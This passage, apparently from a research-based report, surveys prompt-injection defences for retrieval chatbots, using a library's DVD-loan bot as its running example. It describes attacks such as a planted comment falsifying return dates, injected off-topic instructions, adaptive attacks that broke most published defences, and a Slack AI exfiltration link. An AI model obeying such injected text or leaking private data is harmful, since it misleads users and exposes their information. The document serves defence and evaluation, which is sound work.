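Such caution suits the open web, but the library's software can record a document's provenance, meaning who uploaded it and when, and a patron can't change that record by typing in a comment. The library should take the date and author from its own records, attach them to every passage when it splits the document, and show them to the model separately from the text. *ReliabilityRAG* describes a defence that prioritises more reliable documents and still guarantees its answers against a limited number of malicious ones. That guarantee presumably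 depends on the reliability ratings being hard to forge.

Even an accurate date can mislead a chatbot, because the date a file was last edited may differ from the date its rule took effect. If someone corrects a typing error in the old leaflet, the file becomes the newest document about DVD loans. A rule announced in December for the following March is newer than the current rule but doesn't apply yet. The chatbot needs the dates on which each rule starts and stops applying, and staff have to enter them.

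Outdated answer keys, like the one in Park and Lee's OPEC example, make it harder to test whether a system prefers new information. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) describes a manual check of 1,000 questions from each of five datasets. In Natural Questions, 240 of the 1,000 reference answers needed correcting, about four fifths of them because they were out of date.

### Removing outdated documents

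If the leaflet isn't in the knowledge base, the chatbot doesn't need to detect that it conflicts with the current rule. The tests of ConflictRAG and EvidentialRAG didn't compare them with a cleaned-up knowledge base, so they don't show how much of the benefit an operator could get by deleting old files. Deleting them probably helps a lot when rules have changed, since Lewis and colleagues' system named most of the newer office-holders correctly once it had a newer copy of Wikipedia.

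Deleting one file may not remove an outdated rule. The rule can remain in branch pages, in answers to frequent questions, and in the search index if nobody rebuilds it after the deletion. When a rule changes, staff can search the knowledge base for passages similar to the old one and correct or withdraw every copy. They can then ask the chatbot about the rule in several wordings and check which passages it retrieves.

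Some patrons will want the old rule, for example to dispute a fine from last year. The library can keep withdrawn documents in a separate archive, or mark each passage with the dates when it applied and have the retriever search only current passages by default. This filter runs before the ranking, so a withdrawn passage can't take a place in the top five.

The library could also run a conflict detector on its documents overnight, before any patron asks a question. A collection of 2,000 passages has almost 2 million pairs, but comparing each passage only with its ten nearest neighbours leaves at most 20,000. Wang, Li and colleagues report that their two-stage detector costs $12.80 for 5,000 pairs, so checking 20,000 would cost about $51. Staff would get a list of possible contradictions and decide each one. A false alarm would take them a minute to read, whereas the same mistake in a live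 chat could lead a patron to doubt a correct rule.

Deleting documents requires someone to know which rule is right, so it can't resolve a genuine dispute. It also doesn't stop a forger who can add new documents. If two departments publish different loan periods and both believe theirs is current, the library has to decide between them before a chatbot can give a single answer. Until then, the chatbot should give both periods, name the department behind each, and tell the patron whom to ask.

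## Which defences against prompt injection hold up?

Deleting outdated documents does not remove the comment in which a patron tells the library's chatbot to say DVDs have no return date. The simplest remedy would be to stop searching comments, but many chatbots have to search email, reviews or web pages that strangers write. The table shows five points at which a defence can act on such text.

| Where the defence acts | What it does about the comment | Main cost |
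|---|---|---|
| Screening passages | Removes the comment before the model reads it | Some harmless passages disappear too |
| Marking untrusted text | Labels the comment as material to read and not to obey | A few extra tokens |
| Training the model | Teaches the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text | Training, and sometimes a less capable model |
| Checking output | Blocks a reply that breaks a fixed rule | Some good replies disappear too |
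| Limiting actions | Leaves the model unable to do much harm if it obeys | The chatbot can do less for its users |

### Screening passages by risk

A planted page can't hijack a model that never reads it. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, therefore give every retrieved page a risk score before it enters the context. For page d and question q the score is

s(q, d) = σ( b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir )

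Here r is the page's relevance, a measures signs of search manipulation, such as a title stuffed with words from the question, and i measures how much the wording resembles an instruction. The products ar and ir let a and i count differently on highly relevant pages. Training sets b and the β values, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The system replaces any page that scores above 0.974 with the next page in the ranking.

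The researchers tested the filter on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, with 300 questions and four styles of planted page. It reduced the share of cases in which keyword search ranked the planted page in the top ten from 94% to 16%. Two other search methods gave similar results.

These figures measure exposure to planted instructions, which a model may ignore. In a follow-up with 104 planted pages, the filter removed 83. But even without the filter, the researchers could not confirm that either of two small models had obeyed any of the 104, so the follow-up can't show that the filter makes successful attacks rarer. Zhou and colleagues also fixed the planted pages in advance, and the filter's developers had used all four styles while building it.

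The filter wrongly removed about 0.6% of harmless passages. If these errors are independent, the chance that an answer based on ten passages loses at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.006)¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. Most of those answers would be no worse, because another page fills the gap and the lost passage may not have mattered. The errors are probably not independent, though. "Return DVDs to the ground-floor desk" looks like an instruction every time the retriever finds it, so the filter might remove that page from every answer about returns while the average stays at 0.6%. Zhou and colleagues recommend monitoring each source separately because an average can hide this.

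### Screening passages by relevance

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, don't try to recognise hostile text at all. Their program cuts the retrieved text into short spans and looks for the set of spans C that maximises

−½ · log( 1 − sim(q, C)² ) − 0.4 · Var(C)

The logarithmic term grows as the average vector of the chosen spans gets closer to the question's vector. Var(C) measures how far the spans lie from their average, so the formula penalises a set that mixes subjects. An instruction to write a shoe advertisement, hidden in a passage about a building, is far from both the question and the other spans, so including it lowers the score. The program finds an approximate solution, keeps the best 5 spans of a short context or 40 of a long one, and puts the most relevant first.

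With Llama 3.1 70B and short contexts, fixed attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time on average. When the program ranked spans only by similarity to the question, the attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time, so the penalty for mixed subjects helps. The defence slightly lowered accuracy on clean contexts, from 92.5% to 92.2%.

Phan and colleagues then tested the method against an attacker who knew how it worked and wrote injected text to match the document's topic. This attack succeeded 4.8% of the time with short contexts and 23.2% with contexts of about 4,000 words, where accuracy also dropped to 65%. Several other defences did much worse. Two others stopped more attacks, but mostly because they left the model too little text to answer from.

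The library's comment would probably be a hard case for this method. An instruction about DVD return dates is on the same subject as a question about DVD loans, so the program may well keep it. It would keep a forged rule for the same reason.

### Detectors and their false alarms

Some operators use a separate model to label retrieved text as safe or hostile. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) compares several such detectors on 659 cases, each with a question and some retrieved text. Rai's own detector has about 0.5 billion parameters and reads the question along with the text. Context matters because an order to delete earlier output, for example, is normal in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news article.

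| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 69% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 44% | 46% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 89% | 7% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90% | 69% |
| Rai's detector | 99% | 3% |

Rai's detector was trained on cases from the same generator as the test cases, which gave it an advantage. Even so, its false-alarm rate of 2.6% may be too high for some uses. If one case in 1,000 contains an attack, the detector will raise about 26 false alarms for each attack. It also takes about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per question, which a patron might notice.

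The same detector flagged only 2 of 300 planted passages that stated falsehoods without giving instructions. Rai treats this as a limit of the detector's purpose, which is to find instructions that don't fit the question.

Another approach is to clean the text. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, had a language model remove suspected instructions from everything an agent's tools returned. On AgentDojo, a widely used test of tool-using agents, this reduced the success rate of a fixed attack on GPT-4o from 58% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83% to 74%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that such tests use weak attacks and need stronger ones, so they don't take the zero as proof of safety.

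### Marking untrusted text

An operator can surround retrieved text with special markers and tell the model to treat it only as data, which researchers call spotlighting. In sandwiching, the system repeats the user's question after the retrieved text. Both are easy to add to an existing chatbot.

Spotlighting and sandwiching (repeating the user's request) give limited protection even against fixed attacks. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test, spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 58% to 42%, and sandwiching reduced it to 28%. Phan and colleagues tested an attack whose text shifts gradually from the document's topic to an instruction. Against Llama 3.1 70B, it succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 97% with spotlighting and 80% with sandwiching.

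### Training the model to rank instructions by source

Developers can make the markers more effective by training the model on them. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, compare their method with the parameterised queries that protect databases. A program puts the operator's prompt and the untrusted data into separate sections, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't fake a boundary. The researchers trained a model on examples that had extra instructions in the data section and correct responses that ignored those instructions.

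StruQ uses a program to enforce the boundary between instructions and data in the text, but the model is only trained to respect that boundary and can still fail to do so. StruQ reduced the success rate of all hand-written attacks to below 2%. An automated attack that used the model's own parameters to refine its wording still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97% without StruQ.

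Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ shows the model a good response but never a bad one. Their method uses pairs. For an input x with an injected instruction, y⁺ answers the real request and y⁻ obeys the injection. Training minimises

L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy from before training, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change from that copy. In the library's case, y⁺ would be "14 days" and y⁻ "DVDs have no return date". The loss falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more than the old copy did. SecAlign reduced the success of most automated attacks to below 10%, and its designers reported almost no loss of ability.

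Later tests by some of the same researchers contradicted the claim about ability. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, the share of AgentDojo tasks that the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. They traced much of the drop to SecAlign's training, which had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last instruction, which in AgentDojo was often the user's own request, so it returned an empty reply.

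Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the training injections at the start of the data and uses the model's own answers as examples. The model's scores on eight tests of ability fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. When asked to reword harmless commands without carrying them out, the model succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 20% before training. A library's chatbot needs this ability to pass on the rule about the ground-floor desk. But an attack that used the model's parameters still succeeded in 47% of cases, and the researchers say that prompt injection is not solved.

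The training also has to cover the place where hostile text will appear. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% of the time in retrieved text. After training on attacks in retrieved text, a 3-billion-parameter model obeyed 6.1% of them, down from 65.5%. This test used maths problems, so the figures may differ for questions about documents.

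### Why fixed tests mislead

Most of these low success rates were measured using lists of attacks that predated the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks that changed in response to each one. Ten target prompt injection, and two target users who try to get harmful content from a model. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

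| Type of defence | Example | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Spotlighting and sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign, 2025 version | 96% |
| Detectors | ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since only the retrieved text could have prompted them. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign.

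A fixed test shows whether a defence blocks certain wordings, but an attacker can express the same goal in many other ways and needs only one that works. Defences are especially likely to do well on a fixed test if their designers built them using similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors often missed text that looked like an ordinary workplace rule, and a detector strict enough to catch it would also flag many real rules.

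These tests were demanding because the automated attackers had large computing budgets, and those facing detectors could see the detector's confidence score. Someone who posts comments on a library's website gets much less information. However, Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who had only limited feedback. Together, they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

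He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. They tested several defended versions of a small Qwen model. The most successful fixed attack on each version had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. They ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases selected for their vulnerability, which may account for part of the increase.

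He et al. argue that most defences fail because they judge the retrieved text, which the attacker can reword at will, while the user's request stays the same. They therefore trained two small models to reason before each action about whether it follows from that request. The training used attacks that another model had learned to vary. None of six adaptive attack methods then succeeded more than 10% of the time. This defence helps an agent more than the library's chatbot, because when a patron asks about a loan period, giving one follows from the question even if the period is wrong.

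OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack through repeated contests with models learning to resist it. OpenAI used this attacker to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection.

### How well current models resist

Recent models resist nearly all the attacks in older tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks people devised in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind researchers asked whether this meant the problem was solved.

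The test used 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools to carry out a user's request. In each scenario, one tool's result contains text from an attacker trying to get the model to make an unrelated tool call. Most of these calls would be harmless in themselves, so recognising danger wasn't enough to pass. The model had to ignore the instruction because of where it came from. The attacker was a group of AI agents that shared what they learned from each attempt. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

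| Model under attack | After 150 queries | After the full budget of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more robust than the others, but it still gave way in a third of the scenarios within 320 queries. It held out in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries, which would imply about 74% at 320 if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The actual figure was 66%, which suggests that the attacker improved as it went, although 100 scenarios are too few to be sure. The attacker's ability also mattered, since three weaker Gemini models, used as attackers, never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries.

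Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models, so the table shows how well the models resist on their own. A complete product should do better. The library's chatbot, unlike the agents in this study, has no tools to misuse, and the study doesn't measure how often a planted comment would change a model's answer. The results for Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek are still a warning for operators who use open models, because these models score well on general ability but resisted almost none of the attacks.

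### Checking the reply

An output filter is ordinary software that inspects a reply before the user sees it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared nine configurations in April (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, 2026). They put three secrets, such as a database access code, into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an automated attacker posing as a user tried to extract them. The filter blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt.

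Most defences looked strong for the first 25 rounds, each of ten attacks. In longer runs, every defence tested alone, except the output filter, eventually leaked nearly everything. Screening the user's messages failed in round 39, and security rules at both ends of the prompt failed in round 277. Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The paper reports 15,000 attacks on these two configurations, but it describes six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000.

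The researchers attribute this to the filter's independence from the model. The filter is a program that compares two pieces of text, so a prompt that gets the model to reveal a code doesn't change how the filter works.

The perfect score may overstate how well the filter works, because the program that counted leaks searched for the same exact text as the filter. As Deep and colleagues acknowledge, both would have missed a reworded or encoded secret. The other defences together also did better than the headline result suggests. With all of them active but the filter off, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but no secret appeared in plain form, since the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. Their attacks came from the user and not from retrieved documents, though a filter on the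 reply would work the same way for both.

A filter can recognise a secret because the operator knows its exact text, which should never appear in any reply. The operator does not know the exact text of a false answer in advance, and the same words may be correct in another reply. A loan period of "60 days" is false for a DVD but might be true for a school's book collection. To catch the error, the filter would need the patron's question and the correct loan period, and a program with both could answer the question itself. Soft failures are even harder to filter because the reply may contain no false statement.

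The library can still write useful rules for details that take only a few values. A program could look up the current loan periods in the lending system and hold back any reply about DVDs that gives a different number. It could also remove every link that doesn't lead to the library's website, so that a planted comment couldn't send patrons to a fraudulent site.

### Limiting what the system can do

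Links can leak data as well as mislead. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Slack AI, which uses a company's messages to answer questions. An attacker posted an instruction in their own channel. When a colleague later asked about confidential information, the system retrieved both the private message containing it and the attacker's instruction, and replied with a link that encoded the information. Clicking the link sent the information to the attacker. Slack AI only answered questions, so an operator shouldn't assume that a chatbot without tools is harmless.

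Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Meta's "rule of two" allows a system at most two of these unless a person approves what it does. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel, who considers both ideas helpful but incomplete because some attacks work with only two of the three. Fogel also described attacks that were made easier by a list of permitted commands, because the commands the attacker needed were already on it.

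Stricter designs fix the plan before the model reads any outside text. In one of them, CaMeL, an interpreter runs the agent's steps and enforces rules about what each may do. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed only 54% of ordinary tasks. Their own undefended agent completed 83%, though in a different experiment. They also tested a program that strips unnecessary private data from each request to a tool. It reduced the attack's success rate from 58% to 18% and task completion from 83% to 70%.

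A limit on actions holds regardless of how the attacker words the instruction, so it is much less exposed to adaptive attacks than a trained model. However, it protects only against the actions it covers. For example, a chatbot with a fixed plan to search the loan rules and report the result would still report a forged rule.

### Defences for a chatbot that answers and for one that acts

For a chatbot that only answers questions, the library's best protection is to control what the system can read. Staff should approve new documents, leave out patrons' comments unless they serve a purpose, and keep passwords and patrons' records out of the context. A relevance filter and a model trained to resist injection are sensible additions because they reduce accuracy only slightly. Voting across passages limits how much one planted text can change the response, provided that several genuine passages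 contain the answer. Fixed checks on links and loan periods can catch errors that staff define in advance.

A detector for hidden instructions is less clearly worthwhile here, because one injected answer usually does little harm, while false alarms would affect patrons every day. The library could use the detector to flag new comments for staff to review, without applying it to live answers.

If the library now lets the chatbot renew loans and change patrons' contact details, the most important defences belong in the software that carries out these actions. That software should take the patron's identity from the login and never from the model's text, so that an injected instruction can't reach anyone else's account. A renewal is easy to reverse, so it could go through automatically. An attacker could use a new email address to take over the account, so the patron should confirm the exact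 change on a separate screen that the model can't write to.

Screening and training still help a chatbot that can take actions, because they reduce how often an attack reaches these limits. But the library shouldn't multiply their failure rates as if they were independent, because an attacker can look for wording that both passes the filter and persuades the model. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of defences this way. The library should leave an action to staff if it can't accept what would happen when both defences fail.
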